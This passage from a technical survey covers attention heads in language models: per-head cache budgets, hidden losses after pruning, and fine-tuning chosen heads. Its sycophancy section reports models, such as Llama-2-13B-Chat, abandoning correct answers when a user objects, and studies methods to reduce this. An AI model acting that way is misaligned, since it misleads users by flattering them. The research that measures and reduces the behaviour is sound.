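where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$ is the squared difference between the final hidden vectors of the gated and the original model, measured on the repeated words. The second term pushes gates towards zero unless the head is needed. Llama-3-8B has only 256 gates, and training takes several hours on eight GPUs. The heads with the highest gates then keep the full cache. Ordinary text worked less well for training than the artificial task, because few of its words depend on anything far back.

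Since all heads in a group share a cache, one gate per key-value head is the right unit, and the method avoids the mismatch that makes single heads awkward to prune. Sharing still makes the cache harder to shrink. On a test that hides a sentence in a long text, Llama-2-7B, whose heads all have their own keys and values, did about as well as the original when 25 percent of its heads kept a full cache. The Llama-3 model with grouped heads needed 50 percent, probably because a group has to keep everything if any one of its four heads needs it. If retrieval heads were scattered at random and made up 16 percent of the query heads, about half of the groups would contain at least one ($1 - 0.84^4 \approx 0.5$).

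| Largest reported improvement | Separate keys and values | Grouped heads |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for long texts | 2.55 times less | 1.67 times less |
| Speed of writing | 2.18 times faster | 1.50 times faster |
| Speed of reading the prompt | 1.73 times faster | 1.63 times faster |

Xiao and colleagues report minimal loss of accuracy. In a separate check on Llama-2-7B, limiting the retrieval heads to the first and recent tokens made the model much worse at finding a hidden password, while limiting the streaming heads had almost no effect. When they also stored weights in 8 bits and the cache in 4, they fitted 3.3 million tokens of context for Llama-3-8B on one GPU, 6.4 times as many as with standard settings.

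### From two kinds of head to a budget for each

Later methods give each head its own cache budget, rather than either the full cache or almost none. HeadKV scores heads in advance on examples that need both retrieval and reasoning, and gives high-scoring heads more of the cache. *REAL* (2025) guarantees each head a basic amount and distributes the rest in proportion to the heads' scores. *HeteroCache* (2026) gives more to heads whose attention shifts as the model generates text than to heads that keep attending to the same places. For models that also process images, *HybridKV* (2026) first divides the budget between these two types, then among the heads of each type.

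The clearest evidence that heads need different budgets comes from *ARC-KV* (2026), which divides the cache among heads using a fixed allocation for each model. One experiment gave every head an equal budget instead, with the same total. On QuALITY, a test with questions about long passages, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then lost 10.3 points of accuracy with 5 percent of the cache left, 16.2 with 2 percent and 11.0 with 1 percent. With more of the cache left, the smallest loss was 1.7 points. A map of head budgets therefore matters most when memory is very tight.

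Such a map doesn't have to be fixed in advance, though. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ChampionKV*, set the budgets afresh for every prompt. They look at how the last 32 tokens of the prompt attend to the earlier ones and note the largest average attention weight in each head. A head with a high maximum focuses on a few tokens and gets a small budget, while a head with a low maximum spreads its attention and gets a large one. Suppose two heads have 192 places between them and maxima of 0.5 and 0.05. Each head is guaranteed 19 places, and the rest goes to them in a ratio of 1 to 10, which gives them 33 and 159. (A head whose maximum is below 0.01 gets only the guaranteed amount, since such weak attention is an unreliable guide.)

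On Llama-3.1-70B, this improved on SnapKV, which gives all heads the same budget, by up to 2.6 points on a set of artificial long-text tasks. Results against Ada-KV, which also adapts to each prompt, were mixed. Ada-KV had the better average on real-world tasks with the two smallest budgets on the 70B model, and with most budgets on the two smaller models. Chen and colleagues didn't test a fixed head map such as HeadKV's, so their results don't settle whether adapting to the prompt is better than knowing what the heads do. *Every Cache Entry Earns Its Place* (2026) goes further and sets no budgets for heads. It divides one pool of memory among all possible cache entries, wherever in the model they belong.

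ChampionKV's rule seems to contradict DuoAttention's. A retrieval head that focuses sharply on one passage would get a full cache from DuoAttention but a small budget from ChampionKV. The difference probably lies in the information available when each method discards tokens. If the prompt ends with the question, a retrieval head's attention already shows which passage it needs, and the rest of the text can be discarded. But if the user later asks about a different passage, its keys and values may already be gone. A head map is more useful in that situation because it identifies, before the next question arrives, which heads should keep the whole text.

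## What do pruned models lose that the usual tests miss?

Pruned models usually lose memorised facts first and then the ability to follow long chains of reasoning, but they can still use information in the prompt at much higher sparsity. Perplexity and average multiple-choice scores often barely change when these abilities are lost. Most of the evidence comes from methods that set scattered weights to zero throughout a model, but anyone who uses a map to help choose which heads to remove faces the same problem, because the usual tests are the same.

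### Why perplexity and multiple choice miss so much

A perplexity test gives the model the correct earlier tokens at every position in a finished text, even where the model would have written something else. The test averages over all positions, so it can hide serious damage at a few of them. Suppose one token in a hundred is a name or date the model has to remember, and pruning lowers the probability of each such token from 0.5 to 0.05. The average loss rises by only $\ln(10)/100 \approx 0.023$, so a perplexity of 6.00 becomes 6.14, although the model will now rarely give the right name or date. Models with equal perplexity can also score very differently on word problems, as happened when Causal Attribution Pruning and Wanda each removed a tenth of a Llama model's weights.

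Multiple-choice tests miss the mistakes that build up in long written answers, as the results for HARP showed. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has a $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, while a model that is right 99.9 percent of the time has a chance of about 0.90. On a single-step test, their scores would differ by less than one percentage point. The formula assumes that no mistake gets corrected, which is too pessimistic for models that check their own work.

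Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) reported such losses early, in *Compressing LLMs*. They pruned Vicuna, a family of chat models based on Meta's first LLaMA. Perplexity did not change significantly up to 45 to 60 percent sparsity. But on FreebaseQA, which tests factual recall without supplying any text, the models stayed within 5 percent of their original score only up to 20 or 25 percent sparsity, and then failed quickly. MMLU accuracy began to fall at a similar sparsity, but more gradually. In open conversation, the pruned models also used fewer distinct words and repeated themselves more.

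### Facts fail before the use of context

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) tested separately how pruning affects a model's recall of what it learned in training and its ability to use its prompt. They pruned four OPT and LLaMA models of 13 to 33 billion weights with SparseGPT, which removes scattered weights and adjusts the others to compensate. The table shows the highest sparsity at which the average score stayed within 5 percent of the original.

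| What the model has to do | Test | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact | TriviaQA | 30% |
| Recall a fact | WebQuestions | 40% |
| Find the answer in a text | TriviaQA with texts | 50% |
| Find the answer in a text | NaturalQuestions with texts | 60% |
| Give a made-up answer from the text instead of the true one | DisentQA | 70% |
| Learn a numerical rule from 32 examples | linear rule or small neural network | 60% |
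| Learn a numerical rule from 32 examples | decision tree | 70% |

The made-up answers matter because a model could use memory to answer the other questions that come with texts. Jin and colleagues suggest that the number of weights needed to store facts grows with the number of facts, while one small mechanism may be enough for learning from many kinds of prompt. They haven't shown this directly, but models trained at different sizes behave similarly. The OPT model with 13 billion weights does more than 5 percent worse on recall than the one with 30 billion, but when the text is supplied, even the 6.7-billion model loses no more than 5 percent.

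They also pruned only the attention layers or only the MLPs of LLaMA-13B. Removing 60 percent of the MLP weights reduced recall by 14 percent more than removing 60 percent of the attention weights, while both did similar damage to the model's ability to learn a linear rule. This fits the idea that MLPs store facts, but the comparison isn't quite even, because the MLPs have about twice as many weights as the attention layers and so lost about twice as many.

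Removing only attention heads could reverse the order in which a model loses abilities. Under SparseGPT, the ability to answer from a supplied text lasts longest. But Wu and colleagues found that removing retrieval heads harms this ability more than the ability to answer from memory, so pruning the wrong heads could destroy it.

Pruned models are also weak on long texts. Jaiswal and colleagues found that pruned Vicuna-7B summarised short news articles almost as well as the original, but its performance declined more sharply on articles of 790 words or more. Current models accept far longer texts, so this result is a reason to test a pruned model on texts as long as those people will use it for.

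Results differ on how well pruned models follow instructions. Jaiswal and colleagues found that answers to open-ended requests stayed close to their original quality only up to about 25 percent sparsity. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), however, cites work in which instruction following improved while knowledge declined. Both findings may hold, because answering an open-ended request well often requires factual knowledge that isn't needed to follow an instruction about format.

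### The same order in a reasoning model

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, pruned several that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made by training smaller models on the output of its large model R1. These are scores for the 70-billion-weight Llama version under SparseGPT, in percent:

| Sparsity | MuSiQue, from memory | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences |
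|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.0 | 63.3 | 78.8 | 100.0 |
| 30% | 14.0 | 63.3 | 79.3 | 99.6 |
| 40% | 6.0 | 56.7 | 73.9 | 98.8 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 26.7 | 70.9 | 97.2 |
| 60% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 95.6 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.8 | 15.6 |

When MuSiQue is given without its passages, the model has to remember several facts and combine them. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong school students, FOLIO tests formal logic, and Temporal Sequences asks when somebody could have gone somewhere. Each score comes from a single run, and one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the dip on AIME at 40 percent sparsity could be chance. The drop at 50 percent, from 19 solved problems to 8, is too large to be chance. Someone who tested only Temporal Sequences would have thought that removing 60 percent of the weights did almost no harm.

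Zhang and colleagues recommend quantization, which keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits, for tasks that depend on knowledge. At four bits per weight, the Llama model's score fell from 65.6 to 63.4 percent on AIME and from 13.3 to 10.7 percent on MuSiQue, averaged over three runs. Pruning half the weights with SparseGPT lowered the scores to 23.3 and 6.7 percent. Four-bit weights also take up a quarter of the memory of the usual 16-bit weights. The survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) also favors quantization for small models, reporting that it had little effect on reasoning while pruning did significant damage.

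At three bits, however, quantization loses its advantage in preserving knowledge. With the quantization method GPTQ, the model still scored 46.7 percent on AIME but only 4.7 on MuSiQue, less than the pruned model. Heavy compression therefore seems to damage memorised facts in general, even when it removes no weights.

### Answers a model can pick but no longer write

Pruning can also stop a model from ranking an answer first without removing the answer altogether. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the same questions in two formats, before and after pruning half its weights with Wanda. In one format, the model read a passage and wrote a short answer, and in the other it chose among four answers. There were 200 questions in each of nine languages.

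The damage varied widely by language. Accuracy on written answers fell by 1.1 points in English but by 21.3 in Swahili, so an English test would have missed nearly all of the damage. Among the questions that the original model got right in both formats, the pruned model could still pick the right answer but no longer write it in 12 percent of cases in English, 34 percent in Russian, 39 percent in Swahili and 50 percent in Bengali.

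Wen and colleagues then looked at where the right answer had gone. In these cases its first token typically ranked third or fourth out of about 152,000, and the model was set to write only the token in first place. When the team let the model answer ten times with some randomness, at least one attempt was right for 56.3 percent of the questions, compared with 57.0 before pruning. Accuracy on the single most likely answer fell from 46.9 to 37.8 percent. (Ten attempts are no remedy in practice, since somebody has to know which one is right.)

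Their own example suggests that part of the loss is a change of style. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model "the 15th century". The second answer is less exact but doesn't contradict the first. It counts as a failure because the scoring checks whether the model's text contains the reference answer.

Adding one worked example to the prompt to show the expected style reduced the gap between the original and the pruned model from 12.5 points to 1.0 in Arabic and from 23.5 to 5.5 in Swahili. In Bengali the gap shrank only from 10.0 to 7.5, so pruning had probably damaged more in that language than the model's tendency to answer precisely.

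Multiple-choice tests hid the most damage in the larger Qwen3 models, those with 8 and 14 billion weights. The smaller Qwen3 models also lost the ability to pick the right answer, which an ordinary benchmark would detect. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini showed the same gap as the large models.

### Reasoning models that find the answer and carry on

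A pruned reasoning model can also fail by never finishing its answer. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, pruned several open reasoning models with SparseGPT and retested them on difficult MATH-500 problems that the unpruned versions had solved. When sparsity rose from 50 to 60 percent, the accuracy of DeepSeek's seven-billion-weight Qwen model fell from 91.7 to 77.8 percent. Runs that reached the 16,384-token limit without an answer account for 13 of the 14 points lost. The share of finished but wrong answers rose only from 4.5 to 5.4 percent.

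At 60 percent sparsity, the right answer had already appeared in 41 percent of this model's unfinished runs on MATH-500, typically after about 2,100 tokens. If the same share applies to the problems that the unpruned model solved, stopping runs once the right answer appeared would recover about 7 of the 22 points lost on this test.

On harder problems, there is less evidence that pruned models fail mainly because they don't stop. Nguyen and colleagues raised the token limit to 65,536 on the 2025 AIME problems. At 50 percent sparsity, the share of unfinished runs fell from 42.5 to 12.5 percent, but accuracy hardly changed, so most of the runs that now finished must have ended in a wrong answer.

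To test whether the pruned models could still end their reasoning at the right point, the team fed them the original model's reasoning and checked their prediction where the original had stopped. On MATH-500, the seven-billion-parameter model gave the end-of-reasoning token a probability of 0.92 at 60 percent sparsity, but only 0.04 at 70 percent. Below 70 percent sparsity, then, the problem lies in the text the model generates itself, which becomes repetitive. On AIME problems, the probability that one repeated paragraph would be followed by another was 0.33 at 60 percent sparsity, against 0.03 in the original model. A perplexity test can't reveal these loops because, like the replay, it gives the model correct text at every position.

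Such loops can make a pruned model slower than the original. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (Lucas, Behdin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same DeepSeek model took 23 minutes to complete MATH500 before pruning and 135 minutes after half of its weights were removed in the standard way. The pruned model also scored 19 points lower.

### How calibration data decide what stays

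The standard way relies on web text as calibration data, and Lucas and colleagues show how much depends on that choice. SparseGPT prunes each weight matrix $W$ by looking for a sparser matrix $\hat W$ that gives nearly the same outputs:

$$\min_{\hat W}\; \lVert W X - \hat W X \rVert^2 \quad \text{with a fixed number of non-zero weights}$$

Here $X$ contains the matrix's inputs as the model processes the calibration text. If a weight's input is close to zero throughout that text, the formula gives almost no penalty for removing the weight, however important it may be on other text.

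Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its input, so the text used to measure the inputs can change which weight is pruned first. In an invented example, weight A is 0.05, and its input has size 0.1 on web text and 4 on mathematical working. Weight B is 0.02, and its input has size 1 on both. On web text, A scores 0.005 and B scores 0.02, so A is pruned first. On mathematical working, A scores 0.2 and B still scores 0.02, so B is pruned first.

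Lucas and colleagues changed only the calibration data, keeping its size at one million tokens and using the same model, method and sparsity throughout. The problems came from a collection of mathematics or programming tasks. The table shows their results for DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter Qwen model at 50 percent sparsity. The model had 16 attempts per problem on LiveCodeBench, the programming test.

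| Calibration data | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | Time for MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (unpruned model) | 93.6% | 37.4% | 23 minutes |
| web text | 74.4% | 9.9% | 135 minutes |
| problem statements | 81.2% | 22.8% | 116 minutes |
| problems with the model's own working | 90.0% | 28.3% | 35 minutes |

A reasoning model spends most of its time processing text it has written itself, which problem statements don't include. On new problems, calibrating with problem statements kept the pruned model slightly closer to the original while it read the question, but calibrating with the model's own working kept it much closer while it wrote the solution. Calibration works better when the working comes from the model being pruned. With solutions from a 14-billion-parameter model instead, the score was 87.6 percent.

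The results for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B point the same way, with 56.4 percent on MATH500 after calibration on web text and 86.2 with the model's own working. (For problem statements alone the paper gives 47.0 percent, but it prints the identical score and running time for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, so one of the entries is probably a copying error.)

In *Think Before You Prune*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested whether calibration on mathematics sacrifices other subjects, using the same DeepSeek model and again pruning with SparseGPT at 50 percent. Calibrating on textbook solutions to mathematics problems preserved 7 to 8 points more on the harder mathematics tests than calibrating on web text. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, it left the model 2.2 points lower, at 24.4 percent against 26.6. Xiang and colleagues take this as a failure to transfer between subjects.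 But both scores are close to the 25 percent that guessing would give on four-option questions, so both versions had lost whatever ability the test measures.

After pruning calibrated on its own solutions to the same mathematics problems, the model scored 35.1 percent on GPQA. Both sets of calibration data covered mathematics, so the model's way of reasoning, with long deliberation before an answer, probably protected its science score. When the team removed that deliberation from the solutions, their advantage over textbook solutions disappeared.

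Whether the reasoning is correct matters less than which problems are chosen. The model averaged 41.3 percent on three hard tests with correct solutions and 40.6 percent with incorrect ones. Problems that it usually failed preserved 8.6 points more on GPQA than problems that it always solved. Most of this would not have shown up on an easy test such as GSM8K, where the model lost only 3.3 points even with web text.

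A different paper with the same main title, *Think Before You Prune* (2025), finds the same ranking for structured pruning, with generic text worst, task data better and the model's own solutions best. The gains were largest for methods that use gradients to rank parts of the model. *OBC-Prune* (2026) goes further by giving more weight to the sentences that causally contributed to a correct answer. Models pruned this way finish their reasoning more reliably, but Nguyen and colleagues used this calibration in their main experiments and still found many endless runs at 60 percent sparsity.

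Better calibration text doesn't make multiple choice a fairer test either. When Wen and colleagues replaced English calibration text with a balanced mix of languages, scores rose in both test formats, but the gap between them stayed at about 44 points.

None of these tests covers safety. Pruning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so the pruned model needs to be compared with the original on a separate safety evaluation.

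### Does retraining bring the lost abilities back?

Developers often train a pruned model briefly to repair it. *Compresso* (2023) compared its own pruning method on LLaMA-7B with LLM-Pruner, which removes whole units. The LLM-Pruner model had 5.4 billion weights left and was fine-tuned for two epochs, but its MMLU score was still about 12 percentage points below the original's. At the same size, *Compresso*'s method, which trains the model while pruning it, kept 96 percent of the original's score on common-sense tests but only 87 percent on MMLU. Knowledge again recovered less well than performance on the kind of multiple-choice test that pruning papers often report.

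We would expect this if facts are stored in many separate weights. A short run of fine-tuning can restore a general habit, because every example exercises it, but it can hardly restore a fact that no example mentions. Supplying the fact in the prompt may be easier, because pruned models use their context well.

Retraining a reasoning model also generally needs a cluster of GPUs, and DeepSeek hasn't published its complete training process, so Lucas and colleagues avoided it. They recovered most of the lost performance in mathematics using a million calibration tokens and a single GPU. Nguyen and colleagues also leave the pruned weights unchanged. They add a fixed vector to the residual stream, which moves the model from repeating itself towards giving an answer, and they report higher accuracy on six models.

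If one example in the prompt or one added vector can raise a score this much, the model still had part of the ability. A higher score after fine-tuning may therefore mean only that the model has relearned to answer in the right format or to stop. Or other heads may have taken over from the deleted ones, as when positional heads in Voita and colleagues' translation model began to track syntax during pruning.

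The score can't distinguish between these cases, but ablation can help. Suppose pruning removes the head that copies the second operand of a sum, and fine-tuning restores the model's arithmetic. An experimenter could then search the retrained model for heads whose removal breaks arithmetic again. If a different head now copies the operand, the old map no longer describes the model.

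## Can a map tell us which heads to fine-tune?

A map can help choose which heads to fine-tune, but the choice matters less than the headline results suggest. In the best-documented experiment, training 64 random heads achieved more than 80 percent of the improvement from training the 64 top-ranked ones. Some of the more successful rankings also come from an earlier round of training, so they show where a model tends to change rather than what its heads do. Training only a few heads often preserves a model's other abilities, but LoRA, a standard method that doesn't need a map, often does too.

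### How to train only some heads

Targeted fine-tuning starts from a ranking of the heads for one task or behaviour. The experimenter decides how many heads to train, usually by trying several numbers, and freezes the rest of the model. Training then runs as usual, with the model predicting the tokens of example answers and gradient descent adjusting the selected heads to make those tokens more likely.

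In Llama-2-13B, an older Meta model, each head has its own keys and values, and its slices of the query, key, value and output matrices hold 2.6 million weights in total. Training 64 heads therefore changes 168 million weights, or 1.3 percent of the model.

When several heads share keys and values, the usual rule is to train only the query and output slices, because changing the shared matrices would also change the other heads in the group. In Mistral-7B this leaves 1.05 million trainable weights per head, so training 32 heads updates less than half a percent of the model's weights. Training can then change a head's queries and what it adds to the residual stream, but not its keys and values.

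Three comparisons show what the map contributes. The first is the random-head control used in ablation studies, here with training instead of removal. Training the whole model shows whether freezing most of it costs anything. The third comparison is with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 5,120 rows and columns and the rank (the width of $B$) is 16, LoRA trains about 164,000 numbers instead of 26 million. LoRA takes little compute and is widely used, so fine-tuning guided by a map has to outperform it for the map to be worth making.

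### Frozen weights that move anyway

Freezing a slice is harder than freezing a whole matrix. Common training software can switch learning on or off only for a complete matrix, and all the query heads of a layer usually sit in one. Researchers therefore let the matrix train but set the gradient of the unselected slices to zero. With AdamW, the most common optimiser, this isn't enough. AdamW updates a weight $\theta$ by

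$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon} + \lambda\theta\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ are running averages of the gradient and its square, and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. If the gradient is always zero, the fraction disappears but the decay remains:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta$$

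*ALPS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) masks gradients in this way, with a learning rate that starts at 0.00002 and a weight decay of 0.1. Unless the code exempts the frozen slices, weight decay at that learning rate shrinks them by two parts in a million per step, or about 1 percent over 5,000 steps. Smaller queries and keys make a head's attention slightly more even. The effect is probably minor here, but with a learning rate ten times as high, the frozen slices would shrink by nearly 10 percent over the same number of steps. Switching off weight decay for these matrices prevents this, as does copying the original values back after every step.

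LoRA also avoids the problem. If the slices of $B$ or $A$ that belong to unselected heads start at zero, decay leaves them at zero.

### Pinpoint Tuning and the model that always apologised

In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave an early example of using a map to choose which heads to train. They wanted to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. They asked a model a question, told it that they didn't think its answer was right, and asked whether it was sure. When Llama-2-13B-Chat had answered correctly, it nearly always said it had made a mistake, and it went on to abandon 81 percent of its correct answers.

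To find the heads responsible, they used path patching, a relative of activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt in which the user doubts the answer, and replaced one head's output with its output on a prompt in which the user agrees. All other heads kept their original outputs, so the test measured the head's own push on the reply, directly or through the MLPs. The score is the relative change in

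$$F = \frac{y_{\text{apology}}}{y_{\text{apology}} + y_{\text{sure}}}$$

where the two $y$ values are the model's scores for starting an apology and for starting a reply that stands by the answer. Patching L31H35 lowered $F$ by 5.1 percent and patching L16H39 lowered it by 3.8. Only about 4 percent of the heads had a noteworthy effect. These heads also paid more attention than others to the user's challenge (0.46 of their attention weight compared with 0.15).

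Chen, Huang and colleagues then knocked out the heads in order of rank, using mean ablation. The rate of apologies fell from 100 to 18 percent, and accuracy after the challenge rose from 30 percent to the low forties. For this knockout, they don't report a control that ablated randomly chosen heads.

For the training step, which they call Supervised Pinpoint Tuning, they wrote dialogues in which the assistant defends correct answers and apologises for wrong ones. The table shows the results for Llama-2-13B-Chat in percent. "Stands firm" is the share of correctly answered questions on which the model doesn't say it made a mistake, and "keeps answer" is the share on which its final answer is still correct.

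| What was trained | Stands firm | Keeps answer | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.1 | 18.9 | 64.2 | 33.9 |
| all weights | 61.6 | 84.1 | 60.9 | 25.3 |
| top 64 heads | 71.9 | 86.7 | 65.3 | 35.5 |
| 64 random heads (five draws) | 60.1 ± 7.4 | 74.1 ± 4.7 | no figure | no figure |
| LoRA, whole network | 70.0 | 79.7 | 66.0 | 37.9 |
| LoRA, top 64 heads only | 86.3 | 86.2 | 66.7 | 36.9 |

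Pinpoint Tuning reduced sycophancy slightly more than full training did and didn't lower scores on reasoning and arithmetic. It also processed about three times as many examples per second.

Training also made the model less likely to correct its wrong answers when challenged, which neither sycophancy score shows. We can calculate from the published accuracies that the model corrected about 41 percent of its wrong first answers before training and about 13 percent afterwards. Overall accuracy after the challenge still rose, from 30.3 to 47.6 percent, because the model had been abandoning so many correct answers before training.

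### How much did the choice of heads matter?

Training random heads raised the "stands firm" score by 60 points, compared with 72 for the top-ranked heads, and the "keeps answer" score by 55 points, compared with 68. So about five sixths of the gain didn't depend on the ranking. Overlap can't explain much of this, because a random draw of 64 from the model's 1,600 heads would contain only two or three of the top 64. Training random heads also barely changed the model's accuracy before the challenge, from 49.0 to 49.5 percent, while training the top-ranked heads lowered it to 47.0.

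The number of heads trained had a larger effect than how highly they ranked. Training the top 8 heads gave a "stands firm" score of 23.8 percent and the top 16 gave 55.2 percent, both below the average for 64 random heads. Training more than 32 heads hardly raised the score further. A plausible reason is that, to stand by an answer, the model only has to become more likely to open with one kind of sentence, and many heads can learn to produce that change, whatever they did before.

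Chen, Huang and colleagues conclude that tuning the right heads is more reliable, and the spread between the random draws supports this. LoRA also improved when limited to the top 64 heads in the ranking, reaching a "stands firm" score of 86.3 percent. But the paper doesn't report LoRA on 64 random heads, so part of that gain may come from training fewer heads.

The evidence that Pinpoint Tuning protects general abilities is also weaker than it looks. Full training badly damaged the Llama-2 and Mistral models on some tests. For example, Mistral-7B's score on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions fell from 65.8 to 8.2 percent. That is far below the score expected from guessing, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected format. Full training did little harm to the Qwen models. It lowered Qwen-7B's GSM8K score by 0.8 points, while Pinpoint Tuning lowered it by 1.5. The paper suggests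 that Qwen's original training made it more robust. However, in the paper's settings, full training used a learning rate ten times lower on the two smaller Qwen models than on the Llama models. A lower rate might have protected Llama as well.

Changing fewer weights doesn't by itself protect a model. Chen, Huang and colleagues took the fully trained model, undid the changes to a random 98.7 percent of its weights and scaled up the remaining changes to compensate. The resulting model had as many changed weights as the one trained with Pinpoint Tuning, but it scored 26.9 percent on GSM8K, nearly as low as the fully trained model.

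In a preliminary experiment, they also ranked heads for mathematics and trained the top 64, which raised GSM8K accuracy from 33.9 to 43.5 percent. They then averaged the changes from this training with those from the sycophancy training. The combined model kept two thirds of the gain in mathematics and resisted challenges slightly better than the model trained only against sycophancy. So separate sets of heads can be trained for separate purposes and the changes merged later, although the mathematics experiment did not include a comparison with randomly chosen heads.

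### What happened when others repeated it

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used Pinpoint Tuning as a baseline for their own method. They used SmolLM3-3B and 800 true-or-false questions, each with and without a user's false claim. They scored all 576 heads on 128 of the questions and trained the top 32 with LoRA on the query and output slices. After every step, they reset the other heads' slices to zero and checked that those slices had stayed at zero.

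They also supplied the missing control for the knockout. The fraction $F$, here for the sycophantic answer, was 0.43 with the 32 selected heads zeroed and 0.59 with 32 random heads zeroed. This supports the ranking, although the comparison uses one random set and the paper gives no value for the intact model.

For comparison, they trained a LoRA adapter on all the heads with the same 1,600 examples. They tested each model on 100 new questions, using both the training prompt and a version that also asked the model to predict what percentage of people would answer "true". An answer counts as changed if it differs between prompts with and without the user's claim.

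| Test prompt | Heads trained | Answers changed | Accuracy with the claim | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as in training | none | 24% | 77% | 97% |
| | 32 selected | 3% | 96% | 99% |
| | all | 1% | 99% | 98% |
| with the extra question | none | 27% | 73% | 91% |
| | 32 selected | 19% | 61% | 76% |
| | all | 2% | 95% | 97% |

Pinpoint Tuning worked about as well with the training prompt as it had on Llama-2. With the extra question, the reduction in sycophancy was not statistically significant, and accuracy fell by 12 points when the prompt included the user's claim and by 15 when it didn't. All 100 answers were readable in both conditions, so a broken answer format didn't cause the drop. The adapter on all heads improved the model with both prompts.

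Mytsyk and colleagues think that training only 32 heads on one instruction format teaches a model behaviour that doesn't transfer. They may be right, but Pinpoint Tuning also used twice the other method's learning rate and didn't train the keys and values. Each method had a single training run. Without a model in which 32 random heads were trained, we can't tell whether these particular heads were a poor choice or whether any 32 would have failed.

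Targeting also saved little compared with LoRA on all heads. The estimated computation was the same, and training took 112 seconds instead of 155, not counting the time to rank the heads.

The effect of tuning can also fail to carry over to other kinds of sycophancy. Chen, Huang and colleagues tested their tuned Llama-2-13B on opinion questions about politics, philosophy and language research, where a sycophantic model picks the answer that matches the user's stated view. Agreement fell only from 83.5 to 81.3 percent. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, repeated this test after tuning 48 heads in two of Google's Gemma-2 models and found almost no change. For example, the larger model's agreement on the language-research questions went from 98.6 to 98.7 percent. On Syco-Bench, however, which measures sycophancy in four other ways, the larger model improved on all four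 measures, while the smaller one clearly improved on two but got worse on one.

"Sycophancy heads" is therefore too broad a label. The ranking measured which heads push the model to apologise after a challenge, and training them mostly changed that behaviour. The small Gemma model also has only 208 heads, so tuning 48 of them, almost a quarter, is not very precise.

### ALPS: training the heads that moved most

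*ALPS* ranks heads without running any text through the model. It needs two versions of the same model, one before and one after fine-tuning for a task. For each head, it multiplies the query, key and value matrices together and uses softmax to turn the entries of the product into a probability distribution $P_h$. The score is the distance between the two versions:

$$s_h = W_1\big(P_h^{\text{base}},\, P_h^{\text{tuned}}\big)$$

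The Wasserstein distance, $W_1$, is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. The top 10 percent of heads are those that the first fine-tuning changed most by this measure. The team then returns to the original model and fine-tunes it again, updating only the attention weights of these heads.

The next table shows the average scores of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on eight tests of instruction following, science, mathematics and programming. It also shows their scores on GSM8K, one of the eight tests.

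| Attention heads trained | Average, 1B | 3B | 8B | GSM8K, 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 26.5 | 39.0 | 51.2 | 17.8 | 31.8 | 63.0 |
| none | 27.0 | 38.3 | 49.8 | 23.4 | 33.2 | 64.1 |
| random 10% | 27.3 | 39.7 | 50.4 | 22.8 | 35.0 | 62.4 |
| LoRA | 28.2 | 40.1 | 51.2 | 23.7 | 34.2 | 62.9 |
| ALPS 10% | 29.3 | 40.7 | 52.4 | 23.7 | 34.3 | 64.1 |

ALPS beats full training by 2.75 points on the 1B model, 1.73 on the 3B model and 1.25 on the 8B model. Training randomly chosen heads also beats full training on the two smaller models, by 0.71 and 0.76 points, so the ranking can account for only the rest of the gain there. ALPS beats random heads by 2.0, 1.0 and 2.0 points, respectively. This is a clearer benefit from choosing heads than most pruning studies have shown, but the main results don't include repeated random draws, so it's hard to say how much of it is luck.

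On word problems, training no attention heads beats training all of them on all three models and achieves most of ALPS's gain. ALPS scores only 0.4, 1.1 and 0.1 points higher than training none.

The models in the "none" row changed a great deal in training even though their query, key and value weights were frozen, so the MLPs must have been learning. The frozen weights make up only about a tenth of Llama-3.1-8B, so ALPS seems to train more than 90 percent of the model, whereas Pinpoint Tuning trains about 1 percent or less. The comparison between ALPS and the LoRA baseline is uneven, because LoRA freezes all the original weights and adapts only the attention matrices.

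ALPS also affects some heads it doesn't select, because when it selects a query head, it trains the keys and values shared by that head's group. If the selected heads in the 8B model were scattered at random, about a third of its four-head groups would contain at least one ($1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$), and every head in those groups would use the new keys and values.

The exact measure of change matters more than one would expect. Ranking heads by Euclidean distance, the most obvious measure of how far weights have moved, gave averages of 27.6, 38.5 and 50.3. Random selection did better on the 3B and 8B models. Ranking by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two sets of weights, lowered the 3B average to 29.9, almost 10 points below random selection. Choosing heads by a bad score can therefore be far worse than choosing them at random. These results also suggest that picking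 the heads that moved most does not fully explain why ALPS works, since a different measure of movement picks different heads and loses the advantage.

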